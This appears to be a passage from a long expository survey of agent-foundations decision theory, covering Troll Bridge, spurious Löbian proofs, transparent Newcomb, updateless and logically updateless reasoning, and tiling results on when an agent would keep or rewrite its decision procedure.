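The agent therefore still thinks that taking both boxes is worth $1 more than taking one. It keeps taking both and getting $1 a round, when it could get $10. Demski has not proved that this must happen, but he looked for a way for the logical traders to profit and didn't find one. He told a doubtful reader that it would be very interesting if the physical traders could not hold their position.

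Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs as reasonable. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it might think the predictor fills the big box for experiments and would leave it empty if the agent took one box outside an experiment. No observation it makes could refute this. Demski agrees that an agent in that position cannot learn, but he does not think this justifies a rule under which the physical traders win forever. An agent should be able to solve the 5-and-10 problem by trying both notes, and a rule that ignores the results of experiments hinders this.

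### Constraints that take effect through experience

Demski's own proposal is restrictive CDT. It would add enough constraints to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback, but would not require them to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof of "X implies Y" must not force the agent to accept C(Y|X), because a proof of B would then again stop it from crossing the bridge.

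Experiments are supposed to bring the agent's expectations and what it proves into agreement. If the two still disagree about crossing, the agent can gain by crossing to see which is right. Demski expects an agent that cares enough about the future, and does not fear an irreversible disaster, to keep testing the disagreement until it disappears. At the original troll's bridge, each test would give the agent a payoff of 10.

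One way to build this into a market is to change how traders bet on conditionals. At present, a trader who wants to bet on Y given X combines a bet on "X and Y" with a hedge that pays if X is false. Once somebody proves "X implies Y", a bet on "X and not Y" becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of Y goes to 1 even if X never happens. Demski suggests a single contract that traders cannot split into parts. It pays if X and Y are both true and refunds the trader if X is false.

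A trader who relied on a proof of B to buy such contracts on an explosion would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If the bridge held every time, the market could keep pricing a safe crossing highly despite the proof. The refund would also protect the logical traders in Newcomb's problem from losing money on the option the agent didn't take.

This would be a radical change. Philosophers have questioned defining conditional probability as a ratio of probabilities when the denominator is zero, but as far as Demski knows, they accept the ratio whenever the denominator isn't zero. His contracts would depart from it even then. They would probably also need the chicken rule, since a contract on an action the agent never takes is always refunded and so has no meaningful price. Even with that rule, he expects the bridge proof to fail, because this agent might have crossed for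 a good reason, namely a high contract price. In the comments he admitted that the contract "sounds like a huge hack".

### Whether hypothetical absurdity is free

Casper's 2022 introduction concludes from the proposal that, in general, committing to do something that would be insane in a hypothetical case can be useful and has no practical downside. His robot Rob leaves his counterfactual expectation of crossing at its prior value and would cross even with a proof that the bridge will blow up. Crossing in that case would be absurd, but Rob's willingness to do it means there is no such proof, so he never has to. Casper sees the same pattern in Rob's readiness to disobey proofs about his own actions.

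The claim holds for proofs that depend on how Rob would respond to them, but many proofs of danger don't depend on his response. Suppose the planks are rotten, and PA proves from a description of the bridge that it collapses under anyone who crosses. Rob's willingness to cross does not remove this proof. If he keeps his prior and crosses, he falls into the river, and the permissive axiom makes him give up his belief about the bridge only after the fall.

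So Rob has to treat the two proofs differently. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper justifies ignoring the proof about the troll on the grounds that it stems from a contradiction, unlike the proof about the planks. The distinction is sensible, but to use it Rob would have to sort proofs by how they work, and the proposal to separate "silly" implications from serious ones by their shortest proofs already had problems.

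Demski instead suggests that an agent might learn from experience that betting on Y given X is usually wise when it has a proof of "X implies Y", and make an exception for bridges that have held despite a proof that they would collapse if crossed. That would keep it off most rotten bridges. But it would have to gain the experience somehow, and until then it might trust proofs too little at a rotten bridge or too much at the troll's.

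### Conclusive evidence that never arrives

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* found the proposal disturbing even when applied to the troll bridge problem itself. If an agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and is about to cross, then by its own standards it has conclusive evidence that it should not expect anything better. The commenter asked why anyone should trust the agent's judgement about other actions if it ignores such evidence here.

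Demski replied that this was the sacrifice he was making. An agent whose expectations follow every proof fails at the bridge, so any solution has to let expectations differ from what is proved in some cases. He would call the agent's expectation wrong in logic rather than wrong in reality, since he asks it for accurate predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. Besides, although the agent's expectations could disagree with a proof, they never actually do, because the agent never encounters such a proof.

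This last reply is correct for the agent with fixed expectations of 10 and 0, if PA is sound. It is less secure for an agent that works out its counterfactuals by reasoning. The reader who had complained about unrevisable beliefs supposed that such an agent reasons in some system X, and that the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X draws conclusions the way PA does, the original proof works with X in place of PA. If X avoids the proof because it lacks one of PA's rules, the reader argued, a designer could use the weaker logic for everything and would not need a second kind of expectation.

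Demski answered that he intended X to be much too weak for the proof. But he called the concern serious, because a learning system could come to trust PA-like reasoning about counterfactuals and become vulnerable again. He described his aim as making "the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible", which does not show that staying is irrational. The reader pressed this point, arguing that if nobody can say which inference in the proof is bad, then an agent that learns to make good inferences should learn to make this one. Demski's candidate for the bad inference is the step from "it is not the case that I cross and the bridge holds", which is vacuously true of any agent that stays, to "if I crossed, the bridge would not hold".

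*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's proof relies on three assumptions about an agent's knowledge: if it knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B; if it knows something, it knows that it knows it; and it knows every theorem of its logic. The paper shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. It offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem and argues that they are still defensible descriptions of human-like knowledge and belief. Without the theorem, the bridge proof would fail, but an agent would still need some other rule for judging the actions it does not take.

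### An unfinished theory

Demski wrote in 2021 that he had not yet constructed a concrete version of his solution. He had opened the post by calling the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, apart from some mathematics, but told a surprised reader that he should have put it more modestly. The missing mathematics includes the axioms, a proof that agents following them would learn what their actions lead to, and a result about whether such an agent would choose to keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself. Even a complete version would not handle counterfactual mugging, which requires an agent to choose its policy in advance.

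Readers have since asked in the comments whether anyone has attempted this work. One of them described a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book. The theory was not fully formalised and had no account of learning. Its author wasn't sure whether an agent using it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that depended on the problem's setup.

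Kosoy's own research takes a different approach to some of the same difficulties. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2021), she discusses infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. It modifies Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider, or may simulate them and reward or punish them for what they would do. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description of the environment. If that description is correct, the agent eventually does at least as well as the hypothesis implies it can.

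In her exchange with Demski, Kosoy said that such an agent can clearly learn if there are no traps, for example when time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. Demski had written that infra-Bayesianism does not "respect logic" in the way a real solution to Troll Bridge requires. Kosoy asked him for a specific case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for this reason. He had none and said he didn't think such an agent was defective, but he could not see how to pose an interesting version of the problem for an agent whose probabilities need not follow proofs. Kosoy suggested studying it with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of operators such as □, but did not know what the result would be.

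## Choosing in advance how to respond to a proof

An updateless agent could treat finding a proof as one more observation, and decide beforehand whether to follow it. At the bridge, it would compare an agent that stays when it finds a proof that crossing ends badly with one that crosses anyway. This decision can affect whether the agent ever finds the proof. A version of Newcomb's problem shows how this works without any formal logic.

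### Transparent boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside two boxes. The left one holds $1,000, and the right one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the right box if it predicted the agent would take only that box.

An agent that updates on what it sees takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more whether the right box is full or empty. The predictor foresees this and leaves the right box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

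The agent could respond differently to a full box and an empty one, so the problem also has to specify which response the predictor considers. Demski lists the options in *Coherent Care*, an essay in defence of updateless reasoning. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the four possible policies pay as follows:

| If full / if empty, take | Predictor considers response to full box | Predictor considers response to empty box | Predictor requires one box in both cases |
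|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both / one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to an empty right box. If the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, the predictor fills the right box, so the agent never sees it empty. Carrying out this commitment would cost the agent $1,000, but having it prevents the only situation in which the agent would need to carry it out. An agent's threat to jump off a cliff under the chicken rule works the same way.

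A commitment of this kind is useful only if something depends on it. One commenter on *Coherent Care* pointed out that if the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box, an agent that sees an empty box should take both boxes.

### Judging a choice or judging a policy

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that taking both transparent boxes is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he recommended major revisions to a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the theory's favour that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who see a million dollars in the right box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see that the right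 box is empty.

Schwarz's clearest example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent it. He assumes the blackmailer predicts people very well but sometimes makes mistakes, so someone who would refuse can still be blackmailed.

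Schwarz accepts that one could instead ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. But he sees no guarantee that functional decision theory would be the best choice there either, because someone might set out to punish agents that follow it. An engineer could also get an agent to refuse blackmail by giving it a strong sense of pride, without changing its decision theory.

An argument in *Coherent Care* can be used against this way of counting. Demski is answering writers who hold that updateless theories judge policies and ordinary theories judge actions, so the two do not really compete. He objects that a single decision point, meaning what the agent believes and can do at one moment, is too small a unit. He wants to judge a decision procedure by its average result over a whole decision problem, in which the procedure may be used more than once. In transparent Newcomb,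 one such use is when the predictor asks what the agent would do if it saw an empty box. By this measure, an agent that leaves the $1,000 does better.

Demski argues that we need the larger unit to tell whether an agent could face a problem at all. In the Smoking Lesion, an agent that follows CDT smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion don't hold for such agents. It seems unfair to test them while giving them false beliefs. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens.

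Demski offers two definitions of calibration, and only one favours UDT. The other requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even when the predictor is only imagining the agent. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow for the possibility that it exists only in the predictor's imagination, so even an agent that updates has the information it needs to choose well. Demski prefers the first definition because it covers more problems, but he thinks both capture something meaningful. His argument therefore explains why a designer would count over the whole problem, but it does not show that a person facing an actual empty box must do the same.

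Schwarz's objection has less force when the observation is a proof. The objection depends on there being someone in the bad situation who would gain by dropping the commitment, and there are such people when the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. But if PA is sound, it proves only true statements, so an agent that would respond to a proof by making its conclusion false never finds that proof. The agent therefore never ends up in a situation where it would regret its commitment.

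### Two policies for a malicious proof searcher

The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* ended up with 5 instead of 10 because a searcher handed it a valid proof that action 1 was best. Slepnev built the agent to obey such proofs. Suppose it can instead choose between two policies before the searcher starts:

- **Obey:** if the input is a valid proof that some action is best, take that action. This yields 5, by Slepnev's argument from Löb's theorem.
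- **Ignore:** disregard the input and work out the payoffs from the world's code. This yields 10.

Under the second policy, the agent takes an action other than 1 and gets 10. The claim that no other action yields more than 5 is therefore false, so a sound system cannot prove it and the searcher finds no proof. (The searcher must eventually give up, or the agent must act without waiting for it.) An agent that waited for the proof before deciding how to respond would find no flaw in it, because the proof would be valid.

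Ignoring every proof would be a mistake. A proof that a bridge has rotten planks exists under either policy, so an agent does better to obey it. At the original troll's bridge, an agent that obeys gets 0 and one that would cross regardless gets 10. An agent that compares the results of each policy can distinguish the two cases without a separate test for which proofs to take seriously.

### The same problem one level up

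These comparisons were easy because we made them from outside the agent. The agent has to work out what each policy would lead to by reasoning about its own code, and this reasoning is vulnerable to the same kind of spurious proof.

Suppose the agent looks for a proof that obeying yields x and ignoring yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it adopts the policy of obeying, and otherwise the policy of ignoring. This is the 5-and-10 problem with policies instead of banknotes. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, PA proves that obeying yields 5 and ignoring yields 0, so the agent obeys and gets 5.

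A better-designed agent has a similar difficulty if it can prove which policy it follows, because PA then proves that every other policy leads to every outcome. Schwarz raises the same worry about functional decision theory, which has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and every statement follows. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that calculate a policy's expected utility by supposing that they follow it. They note that this supposition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology if the agent does not already know the details of its own policy.

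A designer could apply the chicken rule to policies, or give the agent separate counterfactual expectations about them, but these remedies would still have their old problems.

Choosing a policy also changes nothing for the agents in *Troll Bridge*, because they receive no input. Slepnev's searcher gives its agent a proof, whereas the five-line agent finds the proof about the bridge while choosing. To treat that proof as an observation, the agent would have to choose a policy before doing the reasoning that leads to it.

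### Deciding before doing the mathematics

Logical updatelessness means choosing before taking certain mathematical facts into account. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. An agent that calculates the digit first will refuse to pay if the parity is the one for which Omega asks for money, whereas an agent that chooses its policy before calculating the digit agrees to pay, for the same reason it would with a coin.

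But the agent can't set aside all of mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to compare its policies. It has to know that $5,050 is more than $100 without knowing the digit of π. Demski counts this as a drawback of UDT in *Coherent Care*. The theory needs a prior, the probabilities the agent starts with, and a decision problem does not supply one. He considers the choice of which mathematical truths to include in the prior one of the theory's main philosophical questions.

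The agent-simulates-predictor problem shows that an agent can do worse by learning more. It is Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes and an agent that has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn what is in the second box before it chooses. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, but it may be able to tell from the agent's design that the agent will take both boxes after any simulation. If so, the predictor leaves the second box empty. An agent that decides to take only the second box without running the simulation is easy to predict and gets $1 million.

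The simulation lets the agent see into the boxes just as glass would. A comment on Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) notes that this problem and transparent Newcomb both call for a decision procedure that deliberately ignores certain information, even if the agent has it.

### A prediction that looks fixed

An agent can fall into this trap even when the predictor has exactly as much information as it does. The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses a market's prices to choose between $5 and $10, and explores at random so that false bets about the $10 lose money. The post then adds a large reward for being predicted to take the $5. Suppose this reward is 100p, where p is the market's probability that the agent takes the $5. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring leaves p unchanged. Taking the $5 yields 5 + 100p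 and taking the $10 yields 10 + 100p. The $10 looks better by 5 in every round, so the agent learns to take it. As a result, p falls close to zero and the agent gets little more than 10 a round. It would get about 105 if it reliably took the $5.

The agent can look up p before it acts, and it treats p as settled even though p is the result of a computation about the agent. If the agent chose a policy before looking at p, it could consider how the policy affects the prediction.

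In the post's other problem, the predictor is much more powerful than the agent, but only the agent has seen a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward, say 100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1, for an average payoff of (5 + 110) / 2 = 57.5.

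An agent that has already seen b takes the 10 either way, so it averages 10. If b is 0, the prediction earns it nothing, and if b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. The post describes the same pattern in poker and in keeping secrets. A person with nothing to hide may do well to act as if she had a secret, so that acting this way reveals nothing when she does have one.

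A Bayesian agent could solve this by going back to the probabilities it had before it saw b. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its prices do not change by Bayesian updating. Demski and colleagues point out that its earliest prices can be almost anything, since the market has had no time to compute, so a policy based on them would be largely arbitrary.

### When to act on new information

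*Understanding Trust* uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show which information an updateless agent should act on. The stakes are now $10 on heads and $100 on tails. The coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. The agent sees several practice tosses before the toss that counts.

In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and agree to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected loss of 10 × 10/11 equals the expected gain of 100 × 1/11. In the other version, Omega considers every sequence of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should then ignore the tosses it saw and agree to pay, as if the coin were fair.

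The paper suggests that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when its response has almost no effect on how well it does after other observations or on how likely each observation is. This general condition gives the right answers in the earlier examples. An agent's response to a proof about rotten planks does not affect whether the proof exists, so the agent can act on the proof. But its response to the malicious searcher's proof determines whether there is a proof at all, so it should choose that response in advance.

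Turning this condition into a working theory is harder, because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. Its beliefs change as it reasons, even if it receives no new input. Demski and colleagues therefore make a policy depend on everything the agent believes at a given moment. A logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those prices would be far longer than any of the statements it has priced. Eisenstat has proposed, in unpublished work, a modified inductor that can treat its changes of mind as Bayesian updates on such lists of prices. It remains an open question how to get such an agent to act on its reasoning whenever that is useful.

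### Stopping early and rolling back

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed a simpler approach. The agent would follow ordinary EDT, but one of its actions would be to stop thinking about a topic, and it would periodically consider doing so. At the bridge, it might notice that its line of thought was becoming dangerous and stop before it reached the harmful proof.

Demski answered that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act, so the proposal needs a theory that already describes an agent that improves its estimates as it thinks. Such an agent could not recover if it wrongly classed a useful line of thought as harmful. It would also have to stop thinking at the right moment. Its early estimates are unreliable, so it has to think for a while, but the proof about the bridge is short and may turn up before the estimates are any good.

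The commenter's second idea was to let the agent undo a thought. If it found the bridge proof, it would restore its earlier beliefs and mark that line of reasoning as forbidden. An agent that did this with all bad news would delude itself, so the commenter suggested letting the agent choose its own rule for when to roll back, and expected it to choose a sensible one, such as undoing only proofs of the Troll Bridge kind. An agent can also do worse by thinking too much in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, so the commenter argued that a good way of controlling thought would solve both problems.

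Demski said he had never found rollback appealing. If the agent restores exactly the same state, it will find the same proof again. If it forbids the line of reasoning that led to the proof, it may be able to infer what it found from the restriction. It could avoid this leak by deciding whether to roll back using only what it knew before the harmful thought, but then it is just deciding when to stop reasoning.

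Forgetting completely can be even worse. Demski imagines that Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that Omega is doing this. Suppose the agent works this out, dislikes the thought and rolls back to before it had it. It no longer knows which action earns the reward, so it carries on as usual, and Omega punishes it because it once knew. An agent with a policy would have decided beforehand to take the rewarded action if it ever discovered the scheme.

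Demski calls rollback "phony updatelessness" because the agent tries to appear ignorant after it has used what it learned. He accepts that this may work against a naive predictor. His example shows that an agent can erase a thought and still face its consequences if someone else has already responded to it.

### Information that helps and information that exposes

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logically updateless decisions, argues that no general rule determines which information an agent should act on. An updateless agent can still learn, but for each kind of information it decides in advance whether to let that information affect its later actions. If it does, it can respond well to whatever situation it finds itself in, but other agents may be able to exploit this. For example, if it gives in once it learns of a threat, others have a reason to threaten it.

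Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how likely the agent thinks each situation is. Agents with different priors will therefore choose different policies, and each has to choose before it learns from the others. Two updateless agents might commit to incompatible policies and both do badly. Soto agrees that an agent with a fixed prior maximises its expected utility by being updateless. He doubts that such agents would do better on average in a complex world, because a bad prior can commit them to a policy that stops them from ever acting on better information.

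Proofs involve the same trade-off. An agent that acts on proofs avoids rotten bridges but can fall victim to Slepnev's searcher. An agent that expects many malicious searchers should set its policy differently from one that expects many rotten bridges.

Some researchers have looked for a middle way, called open-minded updatelessness. The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an agent that allows some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. This could let an agent recover from a bad prior, but something still has to determine which changes it allows.

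### Whether an agent would keep its commitments

In the hidden-bit problem, an agent that expects to take the 10 whatever b is would want to commit, before seeing b, to taking the 5 if b is 0. If it could rewrite its own code, it would replace its decision theory.

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join this work, describes tiling as a rather severe requirement that rules out many decision theories which might otherwise seem good.

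UDT looks likely to pass, since an updateless agent already does what it would have committed itself to do. But as late as August 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of no theorem showing that it does. Earlier research concentrated on agents that rewrite themselves only if they can prove that the result will act well. If the rewritten agent acts on proofs in the same logic, the original has to prove that whatever this logic proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to this problem, with a program that accepts provably safe successors but at first cannot prove itself safe.

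*Understanding Trust* avoids the obstacle by using agents that maximise expected utility, since Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. A robot might rewire its circuits so that it responds to some later observation in a certain way. It could also pretend to rewire them and then respond that way anyway. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent may be indifferent to modifying itself but never strictly prefers it.

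The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust its other decisions. A realistic agent does new thinking when it meets a new situation. It should be able to trust its later choices without predicting exactly what they will be.

The remaining theorems therefore use Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself, as the two copies with buttons did. The second theorem assumes that no such coordination failures occur, and the paper acknowledges that the result relies too heavily on this assumption.

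The third theorem has five more detailed assumptions:

- A self-modification changes exactly one response. It cannot change itself or force a further self-modification.
- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- The agent's best response to one observation remains best when it also takes into account its best response to another.
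- The agent knows that it follows this version of UDT, though not which actions the theory will recommend.
- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as it would judge the best available choice to be if it could see which one that was.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Forcing a later response would get it at most the value of the best response, which it already expects to get without self-modifying. The paper admits that the last assumption is strong, like assuming that a chess player knows how good their next move will be before finding it.

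These theorems support commitments about coins and boxes more than commitments about proofs. They describe an agent that has already taken all of mathematics into account, so it never learns anything from a proof. They also assume a fair world, which excludes any troll that punishes an agent for how it reached its decision. The paper ends with conjectures about extending the results to agents that are still working out the mathematics.

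An undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, attempts part of that extension. It first shows that small failures of the strong assumption do little harm. If the agent underestimates its later choice by ε, its preference for self-modification is at most ε. The manuscript then argues that, for an agent that learns over many rounds, the average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero.

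One way to get this result is to assume that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent. A second is to assume that the agent's usual response to one observation is best whatever it does in response to the other, but the agent may then settle on a policy that is not the best overall. A third is to have the agent commit to trying every combination of actions indefinitely, though less and less often.

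That last approach needs no special structure in the payoffs, but it assumes that each combination of actions has a stable average payoff. The Newcomb variant in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* breaks this assumption, because taking the $5 yields about 5 when the market predicts that the agent will take the $10, and about 105 when it predicts that the agent will take the $5.
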